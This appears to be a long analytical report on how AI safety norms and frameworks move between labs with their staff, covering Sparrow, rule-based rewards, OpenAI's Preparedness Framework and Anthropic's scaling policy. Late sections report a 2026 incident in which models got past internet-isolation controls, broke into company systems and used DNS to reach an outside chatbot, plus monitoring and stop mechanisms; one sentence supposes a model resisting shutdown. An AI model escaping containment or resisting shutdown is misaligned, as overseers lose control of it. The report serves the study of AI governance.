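Both methods start from the problem that if raters simply choose the answer they like best, nobody can tell whether they objected to an insult, a factual error or the tone. The Sparrow team therefore wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked raters about one rule at a time. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) also broke good behavior into small pieces, but had a language model do most of the judging.

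| Step | Sparrow (DeepMind, 2022) | Rule-based rewards (OpenAI, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | 23 rules, based on published research on harms and advice from a lawyer | Policies on what to refuse and how, split into yes-or-no statements such as "contains a short apology" |
| Judge answers | Raters try to make the model break one rule, then say whether it did | A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true |
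| Use human labels | More than 14,000 conversations train a large model to predict violations | 518 labeled answers help researchers refine the instructions for the judging model |
| Combine the scores | Average the rule scores and add them to a score for how much people like the answer | Give each statement a weight and add the weighted sum to a helpfulness score |
| Train the chatbot | Reinforcement learning on the combined score | Reinforcement learning on the combined score |

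OpenAI's combined score for an answer is:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is mostly the judging model's estimate that a statement is true of the answer, and each w is the weight that statement gets. For a request the chatbot should refuse, "contains judgmental language" should end up with a negative weight. To find the weights, the researchers generated sets of four answers whose correct ranking they already knew. For each pair of answers, they calculated a penalty:

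penalty = max(0, 1 + reward of worse answer − reward of better answer)

If the better answer scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.4, the penalty is 0.4. It falls to zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

Mu and colleagues tested the result against a chatbot trained on human safety ratings. In evaluations by people, the human-rated version produced no unsafe answers, but it responded properly to only 85% of harmless requests and refused the rest. The version with rule-based rewards avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and also answered 97% of harmless requests. (A third version with no special safety training did better than one might expect, at 94% and 98%.)

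Neither method makes any rule absolute. If one of Sparrow's answers completely breaks one rule and perfectly follows the other 22, its average rule score is 22/23, or about 0.96, against 1 for an answer that follows them all. The team rescaled the scores before adding them, so the gap matters more than its size suggests, but a sufficiently popular answer could still get the higher total. Under Microsoft's draft, by contrast, any violation is a failure. The company's researchers will have to find a way to train for that, because the usual methods add scores together.

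It is unclear whether the idea reached OpenAI through Glaese. Mu and colleagues call Sparrow the work most closely related to theirs and list the differences, but Glaese isn't one of the paper's ten authors, who include Johannes Heidecke, Andrea Vallone and John Schulman. They thank Maja Trebacz, another of Sparrow's four lead authors, who had become a colleague at OpenAI. They could therefore ask someone who had built Sparrow what had gone wrong, which is useful when a paper leaves out the failed attempts.

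OpenAI's researchers could also have developed the method without her. The Sparrow paper was public, and OpenAI had used an early form of rule-based rewards in GPT-4, which it released only six months after the paper appeared. The largest change was replacing human raters with a language model, an approach Mu and colleagues trace mainly to Anthropic's constitutional AI. They found Anthropic's principles too general, however, because an instruction to pick the less harmful answer leaves the model to decide what harm is. Imitation of the two competitors' published work can therefore explain nearly all of the method.

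Problems with human ratings also pushed OpenAI in this direction. When its researchers first trained a chatbot on human safety ratings, it refused every harmless request in their test set, because the raters had seen too few examples of needless refusals. Some raters also preferred answers that gave a suicidal user the number of an American hotline, which would not help a user in another country. Fixing such errors meant collecting new ratings, whereas the researchers could rewrite a rule in an afternoon. But the method needed a capable model as the judge. OpenAI's largest model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and its smallest only 44%, so the method would have been much less attractive a few years earlier.

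The change also removed most of the work that DeepMind's protections for raters had covered. OpenAI took up the technical idea behind Sparrow, but much of the ethical practice around it no longer had an obvious use, because a lab that hardly uses raters to label offensive text has little need for well-being surveys. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces human supervision and may magnify a model's biases, which they recommend checking for.

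Glaese kept working with written rules at OpenAI. She was the last-named author, usually the senior one, of a December 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the relevant safety policy and reason about it before answering. The paper is better evidence that her interest in written rules moved with her, although the policies were OpenAI's and the technique depends on reasoning models that didn't exist when she worked on Sparrow.

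Glaese's influence could grow considerably. Stan reported that OpenAI made her vice president of both safety and research when it merged the two organizations in July 2026. Researchers who want to launch a model and safety staff who want more time now both answer to her. She has more authority than Dylan Scandinaro had as head of preparedness, and she has built credibility inside the company over several years.

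But that authority is recent, and OpenAI gave it to her for its own reasons. According to Stan, it was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organization under a research leader, so she didn't bring the arrangement with her. Any later change in how OpenAI handles launches will also be hard to attribute to DeepMind rather than to her years at OpenAI.

### Geoffrey Irving and the idea of debate

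Geoffrey Irving has pursued the same research program at three employers. At OpenAI in 2018, he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Each system would have a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge might reach the right answer on a subject too difficult for the judge to check alone.

Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019 and became one of Sparrow's three supervisors. The project partly served his older interest in debate. Glaese and colleagues wrote that they chose a chatbot in part to gain experience for a time when AI systems would help people supervise other AI systems through conversation. As an example, they described how several of them discussed whether one of Sparrow's answers in a short chat about dating broke a rule. The first to object was wrong, a second corrected the mistake but missed a different flaw,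 and a third noticed it. If experts need that much discussion to judge a short chat, a lone rater is unlikely to judge a hard case well. Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for debate was mixed at the time.

Irving then became research director, and later chief scientist, of the organization now called the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in late 2023. The institute soon had a program on debate. In 2025 he and three colleagues there published a sketch of how a lab could use debate to argue that a model is safe enough to use. He has therefore worked on debate in every job he has held since 2018.

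As Chris Olah did with interpretability research, though, he took his own idea with him. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind ever required debate, and staff at both launched models without it. DeepMind researchers kept publishing about debate after he left, so in this case the research continued at both his old employer and his new one.

The institute is an unusual destination because it has no models of its own to launch, so a norm against releasing untested models can't bind its staff as it binds a lab's. But it tests models from several labs before release and publishes advice on how to show that a model is safe. Irving can therefore try to influence what OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind expect of themselves all at once, which no one who joined a single lab could do. However, the labs can ignore his advice more easily than staff can ignore a manager's instructions.

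### The founders of xAI and Mistral

Three former DeepMind engineers, Igor Babuschkin, Manuel Kroiss and Toby Pohlen, were among the twelve founders of xAI in July 2023. Pohlen had helped with Sparrow, and Glaese and colleagues thank him for his work on the infrastructure that ran the language models. Research on law firms suggests that founders are best placed to pass on a former employer's practices, although Elon Musk was in charge of xAI.

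xAI had very little safety policy in its first two years. In May 2024 it promised, along with 15 other companies, to publish a safety framework by the following February. It met the deadline with an eight-page draft that applied only to future models not yet in development. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, a TechCrunch article from May 2025, reported that the company had then missed its own deadline for a finished version. That July, xAI's Grok chatbot praised Hitler in public posts. A day later the company launched Grok 4 without a safety report, and safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it for this.

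xAI published the finished framework and a report on Grok 4 in August 2025, just after its second anniversary. The framework relied partly on two tests called WMDP and MASK. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had helped create both, and he had advised xAI since its launch. The choice of tests therefore points to an outside adviser rather than to the founders from DeepMind.

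Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. Mensch came from DeepMind, where he had been a lead author of the research behind Chinchilla, the language model that the Sparrow team built on. Lample and Lacroix came from Meta, which was already giving away the weights (the numbers needed to run or modify a model) of some of its models.

In September 2023 Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, for anyone to download, and stated that the chat version had no moderation mechanism. In a paper two weeks later, it offered developers an optional safety instruction. With that instruction, the model refused all 175 harmful requests in a test set. Mistral also signed the May 2024 promise to publish a safety framework, but it wasn't among the twelve companies METR listed as having such policies in early 2025.

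Mensch would probably say that Mistral did have a safety norm. He has argued that governments should regulate the products people build with AI rather than the underlying models, and that open models are safer because more people can inspect them. On this view, whoever builds the chatbot is responsible for moderation. That is a norm, but it is much closer to Meta's practice at the time than to DeepMind's, since DeepMind had not released Sparrow.

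### Whether only safety specialists carry norms

One possible explanation for most of these cases is that norms move only with people who worked on safety and were hired to continue that work. This was true of Glaese and Irving, and of Jan Leike when he left DeepMind for OpenAI. In each case, a recognizable line of safety work continued at the new employer. The engineers who helped found xAI and Mistral had built models at DeepMind and kept doing so at their new companies.

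Suleyman is the main counterexample to the rule that safety norms move only with people hired to work on safety. He was an executive whom Microsoft hired to run its consumer AI products, yet his division wrote one of the stricter public codes for how a model should behave. He is an imperfect counterexample because he had promoted ethical oversight at DeepMind and had just published a book about the dangers of AI when Microsoft hired him. But a rule that excludes him would miss how much a senior manager's personal views can matter.

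Babuschkin is a more ambiguous exception. He left xAI in August 2025 to start an investment firm that supports AI safety research, among other things. If he already cared about safety as a founder, his concern had little effect on xAI's published policies in two years. He may also have become concerned while at xAI, in which case he didn't bring that concern from DeepMind.

The larger difficulty is selection, because people with different views about safety probably sorted themselves into different jobs within DeepMind and then into different companies afterward. Someone who thinks a lab should finish its safety tests before a launch is unlikely to join a start-up racing to catch up with its rivals. Mensch has said publicly that he doesn't believe in AGI, so he had little reason to adopt precautions against it at any employer. The founders of xAI and Mistral may never have held the safety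 norms in question, in which case their companies aren't evidence about whether people who do hold such norms take them to a new lab.

There are also only two cases. Babuschkin, Kroiss and Pohlen all went to the same company, so they count as one, and the only other case is Mistral. Both companies were young and far behind the leaders, which is enough to explain thin safety policies, whoever founded them. Even Anthropic took more than two years to publish its Responsible Scaling Policy. The dates also don't match well, partly because DeepMind has used non-compete terms that kept some British staff from joining rivals for up to a year.

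Even safety specialists did not bring all of DeepMind's practices with them. Glaese and Trebacz came from a team that had built a chatbot and not released it, and they joined OpenAI, whose business was releasing chatbots. There is no sign that OpenAI became more willing to hold models back because of them. The specialists' research moved with them most reliably, and a new employer can add research without giving anything up. Delaying releases costs money, and researchers can't make it a habit unless the people who set launch dates agree.

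Glaese now has some say over those dates, and Suleyman runs a division that is about to train models under its own code. If Microsoft holds back an MAI model in 2027 because the model resists being switched off, Suleyman, who was hired to build products, will have helped establish a safety norm, though it would be hard to attribute that norm to DeepMind.

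## What a lab keeps after its safety staff leave

If safety norms depend on the people who hold them, a lab should become less careful as its safety staff leave and stay careful if they remain. OpenAI has repeatedly lost safety leaders since 2020, while most of Anthropic's founders have stayed, so comparing the two companies comes close to testing both predictions.

A lab keeps a norm or practice if people there still follow it after those who began it have left. In a 1961 experiment, the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell seated small groups in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light moved. The light was still, but people who judged it alone typically said it had moved about four inches. The researchers planted assistants in the groups to say it had moved about 15 inches. They then replaced the members one at a time, and continued after all the assistants had gone.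 Newcomers kept giving inflated answers for four or five more rounds of replacement before the estimates drifted back to normal.

So a norm can last for a while after the people who started it leave. But the inflated estimates cost nobody anything, whereas waiting for safety tests costs a lab money each time. A safety norm may therefore fade faster unless something maintains it.

Fast growth makes it harder for a lab to keep its norms. Suppose a lab has 100 staff who all hold a norm, loses a fifth of its staff each year and still doubles in size each year. After three years, about 51 of the original 100 remain (100 × 0.8³) in a company of 800. If staff still hold the norm, the lab must have taught it to hundreds of newcomers. OpenAI's situation is similar. David Robinson, who wrote its launch safety reports, quit in October 2026 after three and a half years there. He wrote in an essay that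 this made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", a line quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

### What can hold a norm in place

Documents are the easiest thing for a lab to keep. Someone who joined last month can read that a model with a certain ability needs certain safeguards, and can hold an executive to that requirement, though executives can also rewrite the document.

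A duty assigned to a job remains when the employee leaves, provided the lab fills the job. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, requires the company to formally review it at least every 12 months and lets leaders such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel propose changes, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, left that summer, but the power to propose changes stayed with the post.

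Release procedures can survive even if nobody feels strongly about them. If a model can't launch without a safety report, the product team itself will want someone to finish the report. (It will also want the report quickly, so the same pressure that preserves the procedure can make it shallower.)

A norm, as opposed to a practice, probably survives because new hires learn from their colleagues which rules are serious. This learning is very hard to observe from outside. Staff can blame a colleague for breaking a promise only if they know about the promise, and one former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety work there was so compartmentalized that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

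Outside obligations bind a company regardless of who works there. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But these rules leave many decisions to the company. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can weaken it later if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The processes in OpenAI's framework mostly apply to models it has released, and only in some cases to models it uses internally. OpenAI notes that it also has safety practices that go beyond what the law requires, and only its own staff can keep those in place.

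### The teams OpenAI closed

Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on the long-term dangers or purpose of AGI. The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups. When Leike publicly criticized the company, Sam Altman agreed that it had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. John Schulman took over alignment research but left for Anthropic three months later.

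The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the wider world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. In his announcement, which Obsolete quotes, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and said that limits on what he could publish were one reason he was leaving. OpenAI said it supported his wish to do policy research outside the industry, and moved his team's members to other departments.

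The third was the Mission Alignment team, which Altman set up in September 2024 to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, rather than to align models. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven members to other teams in early 2026 and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. An OpenAI spokesperson called the change routine reorganization at a fast-moving company.

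Superalignment and AGI Readiness may have ended because their leaders left, much as interpretability research at OpenAI had faded after Chris Olah left. Mission Alignment disappeared even though Achiam stayed at OpenAI, so a leader's departure doesn't explain all three cases.

A better explanation may be that OpenAI could launch its products without any of the three teams. Superalignment did research on a future problem, AGI Readiness gave advice, and Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission. No release procedure required their approval, so closing them didn't delay any launches. OpenAI still does a great deal of alignment research, and it may be right that this work goes better when it is spread through the company. But a researcher who now works on a product team and thinks OpenAI isn't ready for AGI no longer has a manager whose job is to pass that warning on.

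### The Preparedness Framework under changing leaders

OpenAI's Preparedness team lasted much longer. The company's Preparedness Framework required staff to assess a model's dangerous abilities before launch, so someone had to do the work even when the team had no leader.

OpenAI's preparedness team often had no head, or a new one. Aleksander Madry, the first head, moved to other work in July 2024. Obsolete quotes a former senior employee who found this especially alarming because, at one point, Madry was the only person with a safety role "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him, while Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day. Quiñonero Candela had stepped down by April 2025. OpenAI then spread the work across several teams and put safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends safeguards. Its chair, Sandhini Agarwal,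 had been at OpenAI for five years.

The company published its revised framework the same month. A spokesperson said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing it, so this wasn't simply a case of newcomers undoing what their predecessors had built. The main changes were:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that OpenAI tracks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
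| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk of medium or below after safeguards | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently" minimize the risk |
| Condition for further development | Risk of high or below after safeguards | A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too |
| Tests on versions trained to be more dangerous | Promised | No longer promised |
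| If a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |

OpenAI kept the basic design. It still promised to look for dangerous abilities, sort them by severity and withhold a model until it had safeguards to match. Company leaders still made the decision, with advice from the committee and oversight from the board. Some of the cuts are defensible. OpenAI argued that it could deal with persuasion better through its usage rules, and a framework with two levels is easier to apply than one with four.

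Two of the changes loosened the policy in ways that matter more. One dropped the testing of models given extra training in, say, bioengineering. Such testing shows what an attacker could get out of a model with some effort, and testing only the ordinary version may underestimate the danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was happy overall to see the update but criticized the company for "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping this test. The other change, the provision on rivals, made one lab's caution partly dependent on another's. OpenAI set the conditions that it would first confirm that the risks really had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

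OpenAI also seems to have become less strict in practice that spring. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. It had earlier released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that it wasn't very fair to describe the testing as reduced.

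Yet OpenAI's staff first put the framework's central rule to real use while the company had no head of preparedness. In July 2025, a year after Madry had moved on, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time when it launched ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards against helping to make biological weapons. The company didn't advertise for a new head of preparedness until that December, when Altman said the job would include the safety of running systems that can improve themselves, as Fortune (2025) reports. By the time Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic to fill the post in February 2026, OpenAI had also given a new coding model a High rating for cybersecurity, according to The Decoder.

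The board's safety committee had a similar history. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, five of its members held technical or safety jobs at the company. Within a year, only Matt Knight, the head of security, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, were still in those or similar roles. Altman had also left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. The committee was still overseeing safety decisions in November 2026.

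This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI retained a practice. It is weaker evidence of a norm, since staff may have assigned the ratings only because the framework required it. The ratings are also weak evidence of the quality of the tests behind them, and a team whose leaders are replaced several times in two years is likely to lose the unwritten knowledge that makes tests useful. OpenAI kept the framework through another change in July 2026, when Scandinaro stopped leading the team and the company disputed reports that it had disbanded the team.

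### Heidecke and Robinson

Heidecke's career illustrates how a lab can pass on its habits. He joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, a few months after Amodei's group had left, and took over as head of safety systems in 2024 when Lilian Weng gave up the job. He had about three years to learn how OpenAI handled safety before he was in charge of it. When he left in July 2026, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Stan reports that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head.

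OpenAI's caution seems not to have depended on Heidecke alone, since the company canceled GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months later. His replacements, Jain and Glaese, may have been as careful as he was, in which case the norm could still depend on individuals. But even then, OpenAI as an institution would have helped preserve the norm by choosing careful replacements.

Robinson's case is harder to describe as successful retention of safety practices. His reports were a well-established practice that has outlasted him. Six weeks after he quit, OpenAI still listed a published safety report among the steps for releasing a frontier model. He objected instead to a habit the company had kept. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, and that this method "guarantees periodic failures" which grow as the models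 do. OpenAI calls the method iterative deployment and defends it by arguing that nobody can foresee every problem in a laboratory, so it is better to meet them one at a time, while each is still small.

Constantin reports that OpenAI replied to Robinson by listing its new security measures and saying it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. That answers part of Robinson's criticism, since trial and error is tolerable if the errors stay manageable, but he evidently doubted that they would.

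Labs have kept iterative deployment through nearly every departure in this period. It has commercial advantages, so new managers have little reason to question it, and staff who dislike it can leave. Labs that struggle to keep an expensive norm may easily keep a profitable one. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has connected those dismissals to Robinson's resignation, but each exit changes which habits the remaining staff consider normal.

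### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic changed its safety rule even though its safety staff stayed. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't meet the policy's safety standards for them, whatever other companies were doing. In the third version, from February 2026, Anthropic removed this commitment. It promised instead to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. It also promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

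Suppose Anthropic is training a model that could help someone start a pandemic, it has no adequate way to prevent this, and a competitor is slightly ahead. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to stop, but the 2026 policy lets it continue as long as it reports the risk and keeps its safeguards at least as good as the competitor's.

Anthropic's main reason, as The Straits Times summarizes it, was that if one company paused, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and leave the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who came from OpenAI, told *TIME* much the same. Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could meet the strictest of Anthropic's old standards alone.

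Critics find this unconvincing. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and the point of promising in advance was to bind the company when stopping became expensive. Anthropic had also been weakening the policy for some time, and had already dropped a promise to define the safeguards for the next level of danger before training models at the current one. Its defenders can answer that the original pledge was partly an attempt to get other labs to make the same promise, and that keeping it after they hadn't would have put only Anthropic at a disadvantage. Both points seem fair. But Anthropic's commercial interests and its new argument favored the same decision, so we can't tell from the argument alone which of them was decisive.

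This result counts against a simple version of the claim that safety norms depend on who works at a lab. Amodei, Kaplan and most of the other founders were still there, with far more power than safety staff usually have, yet the pledge lasted less than three years. Outsiders couldn't rely on the founders' presence to preserve it. If anything, their presence made the change easier, because staff who trust their leaders' motives are less likely to fight them over wording.

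Anthropic's founders may never have held the norm that outsiders read into the company's pause pledge. Amodei argued at OpenAI in 2019 that other companies would build dangerous models anyway, so it was better for a careful lab to get there first. Anthropic's reasoning in 2026 is nearly identical. Jacob Coxon, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 and resigned that September, said his colleagues at Anthropic also believed that "no one else will act responsibly" and that they must therefore build the technology themselves. If so, the founders held the same belief for seven years, and the pause pledge never fully matched it.

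Amodei's later behavior also fits this reading. In July 2026 he joined more than 1,000 people in the industry in asking the American government to support a coordinated slowdown. He could consistently sign that letter and drop the pledge if he believed that everyone should stop together and that stopping alone is useless. Anthropic also held back Mythos for months that year, so it was still cautious about releases after dropping its promise about training. Many of its staff may also have expected more of the company than its leaders did. Several of them publicly endorsed Coxon's criticism, but the founders, not the staff, had the authority to change the policy.

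### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. OpenAI had retained its Preparedness Framework, but the framework was of limited use here because most of its rules apply before a release.

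According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by immediately stopping frontier models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could run code or reach the internet. It restarted each kind of work only after checking it. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Before the incident, it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Afterward, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. This monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

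Part of this response came from the old framework. The suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking triggered stricter security for any work involving it. Critical means that a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first Critical one the company had given. Madry's team had created the category in 2023. Nearly three years later, after several changes of leadership, other people used it to slow down a flagship product. This is the best single piece of evidence that OpenAI had retained a safety practice.

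The new procedures were soon tested. On September 20, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August, OpenAI had written that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. That rule was for the most serious alerts, and this one may have been rated lower. If the rule did apply, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

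OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. It has since built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system helps only if someone gives that order, and most of the delay in September seems to have come before that, while people were deciding what to do. How quickly a junior employee dares to stop an expensive training run depends on what they expect their colleagues to think.

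OpenAI also changed its position during the second pause, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, but OpenAI called those an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

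Staged reviews are further along. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, it divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and public release. A review of both the model and its safeguards stands between each stage and the next:

| Stage | Access | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
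| Use by staff | The internet, OpenAI's internal chat and its source code | The model's own good behavior, filters that block dangerous actions, monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' tasks and systems | Good behavior, filters, and investigations of misuse afterward |

OpenAI doesn't yet trust training alone to make a model safe, 日本時事新聞 explains, so it first contains a new model and releases it to its own staff only after testing how it behaves and how easily people can monitor it. Any employee can also propose that the company disclose an incident to the public, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. This gives staff a formal way to object, which could matter more to a safety norm than any of the technical controls.

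All of this happened after Amodei, Leike, Brundage, Weng and Heidecke had left. A lab can evidently become more careful after losing the people best known for urging caution. That is a serious problem for the view that safety norms depend on particular individuals, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI holds those norms as an institution. OpenAI introduced most of the new measures after a public disaster rather than keeping them from earlier staff, and executives who cared only about lawsuits and regulators might have ordered many of the same measures.

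The departed staff also kept some influence. METR and Redwood Research each investigated the July incident and published a report on it. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work on alignment at OpenAI, and others from OpenAI had gone to Redwood after the 2020 split. Some of the pressure on OpenAI therefore came from organizations its former staff had built. Many people still at the company cared about safety, including Pachocki, who had been there throughout and called for "extreme caution" in September.

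Altman and Pachocki stayed at OpenAI, and Amodei and Kaplan stayed at Anthropic, so leaders staying can't explain why OpenAI tightened its rules in the same year that Anthropic gave up its best-known promise. OpenAI's leaders were reacting to harm their own models had already done, while Anthropic's were considering a future pause that would have helped their competitors.

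## How frontier safety frameworks spread between labs

After leaving OpenAI, the researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano worked on the idea that led to both OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the pledge that Anthropic dropped in 2026. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind, and California and the European Union had made them part of their rules for AI developers.

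Frontier safety frameworks are easier to trace than norms because companies date them and often credit their sources. Each time a lab adopts one, an observer can check whether anyone had changed jobs, whether the lab had read someone else's text, and whether a government or a rival had given it a reason to act.

### What a framework contains

The first general outline was METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which the group published under its old name, ARC Evals. It has five parts:

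- limits, meaning the abilities that would make it unsafe to continue with the lab's existing protections
- the protections the lab needs for models at each level of danger
- tests that catch warning signs early
- the lab's response if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready, including whether it will pause
- ways for the board and outsiders to check that the lab does all this

In METR's example, tests show that a new model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The lab must then prevent everyone, including its own staff, from getting this help, and prevent thieves from copying the model's weights. If it can't control what users get, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and stop developing models with this ability until its security improves. A lab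 that meets both requirements may keep selling the model, which would probably be useful for medicine too.

METR's outline also let a lab keep building stronger models if it thought its rivals' models were unacceptably dangerous and it had run out of other ways to stop them. But the lab would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that doing so was no longer safe. OpenAI and Anthropic added provisions about rivals to their policies years later, and METR's outline was a precedent for these, though it required a more embarrassing admission.

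The labs built different systems on this outline. Anthropic gives each model an overall safety level, loosely based on the levels biologists use for dangerous germs. A chess program is at level 1, and a model that substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe through misuse is at level 3. OpenAI's first version rated a model separately in four areas, including cybersecurity. Google DeepMind lists "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the lab adds safeguards.

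### The idea at Christiano's nonprofit

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, after leaving OpenAI in 2021. Barnes followed him there in the summer of 2022 and built up a group that tested AI models. In December 2023 the group became a separate nonprofit, METR.

In episode 34 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research, Barnes described how the idea developed. From late 2022 she, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk tried to work out what a lab could promise that would be "about as good as you can do". They first thought that labs should make a safety case for each model and have someone review it. Then they considered a common standard specifying which safeguards every lab needed at which point.

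The common standard proved too difficult to write, because the same safeguard was easy for one lab and hard for another. Google, for example, already had a team with isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, and OpenAI had nothing similar. A standard that covered every case would have needed many exceptions, and a simple one would have been much stricter than necessary. Barnes and her colleagues therefore decided that each lab should set its own red lines, and hoped that public pressure would make those lines stricter over time.

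Barnes and Christiano developed the policy outside any lab. OpenAI apparently had no such policy in 2022, so this case doesn't meet the first condition for a norm to have moved with OpenAI's staff. Barnes may have brought a related interest from OpenAI, since METR's short biography *Beth Barnes* mentions that she helped the company develop safety targets and checked some of its models before release. She and Christiano also knew from experience how a lab makes decisions, which presumably helped them judge what one might agree to.

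### Anthropic goes first

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR's outline, so whatever it took from Barnes's group must have come through direct contact rather than from the published outline.

When Anthropic announced its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it thanked ARC Evals for originating the approach. The policy's first version describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Barnes thinks the central idea, a promise not to build stronger models past a certain point, mostly came from her group, but she adds that there was "definitely some amount of independent development" at Anthropic. Dario Amodei devised the system of safety levels. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered that November, he said he had written several drafts from scratch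 and spent 10% to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, and that one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs.

There is no record of anyone leaving ARC Evals for Anthropic to write the policy. The idea reached Anthropic through relationships that people had formed at earlier jobs. Christiano and Amodei had worked together at OpenAI and co-written papers. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanks for help with its outline, had once shared a house with Amodei. Christiano was also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's board had to consult before changing the policy.

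Governments were already interested. The policy cites emerging government policy, and METR's outline refers to a speech by a British minister and a press release from a California state senator that both discussed responsible scaling. Neither government required anything yet, and no rival had published such a policy, so outside pressure explains this step less well than any later one.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow

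Before the British government held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, it asked the leading companies to describe their policies on scaling. In its update for the summit, OpenAI said it was working on a Preparedness Framework. It published the framework on December 18, three months after Anthropic published its own.

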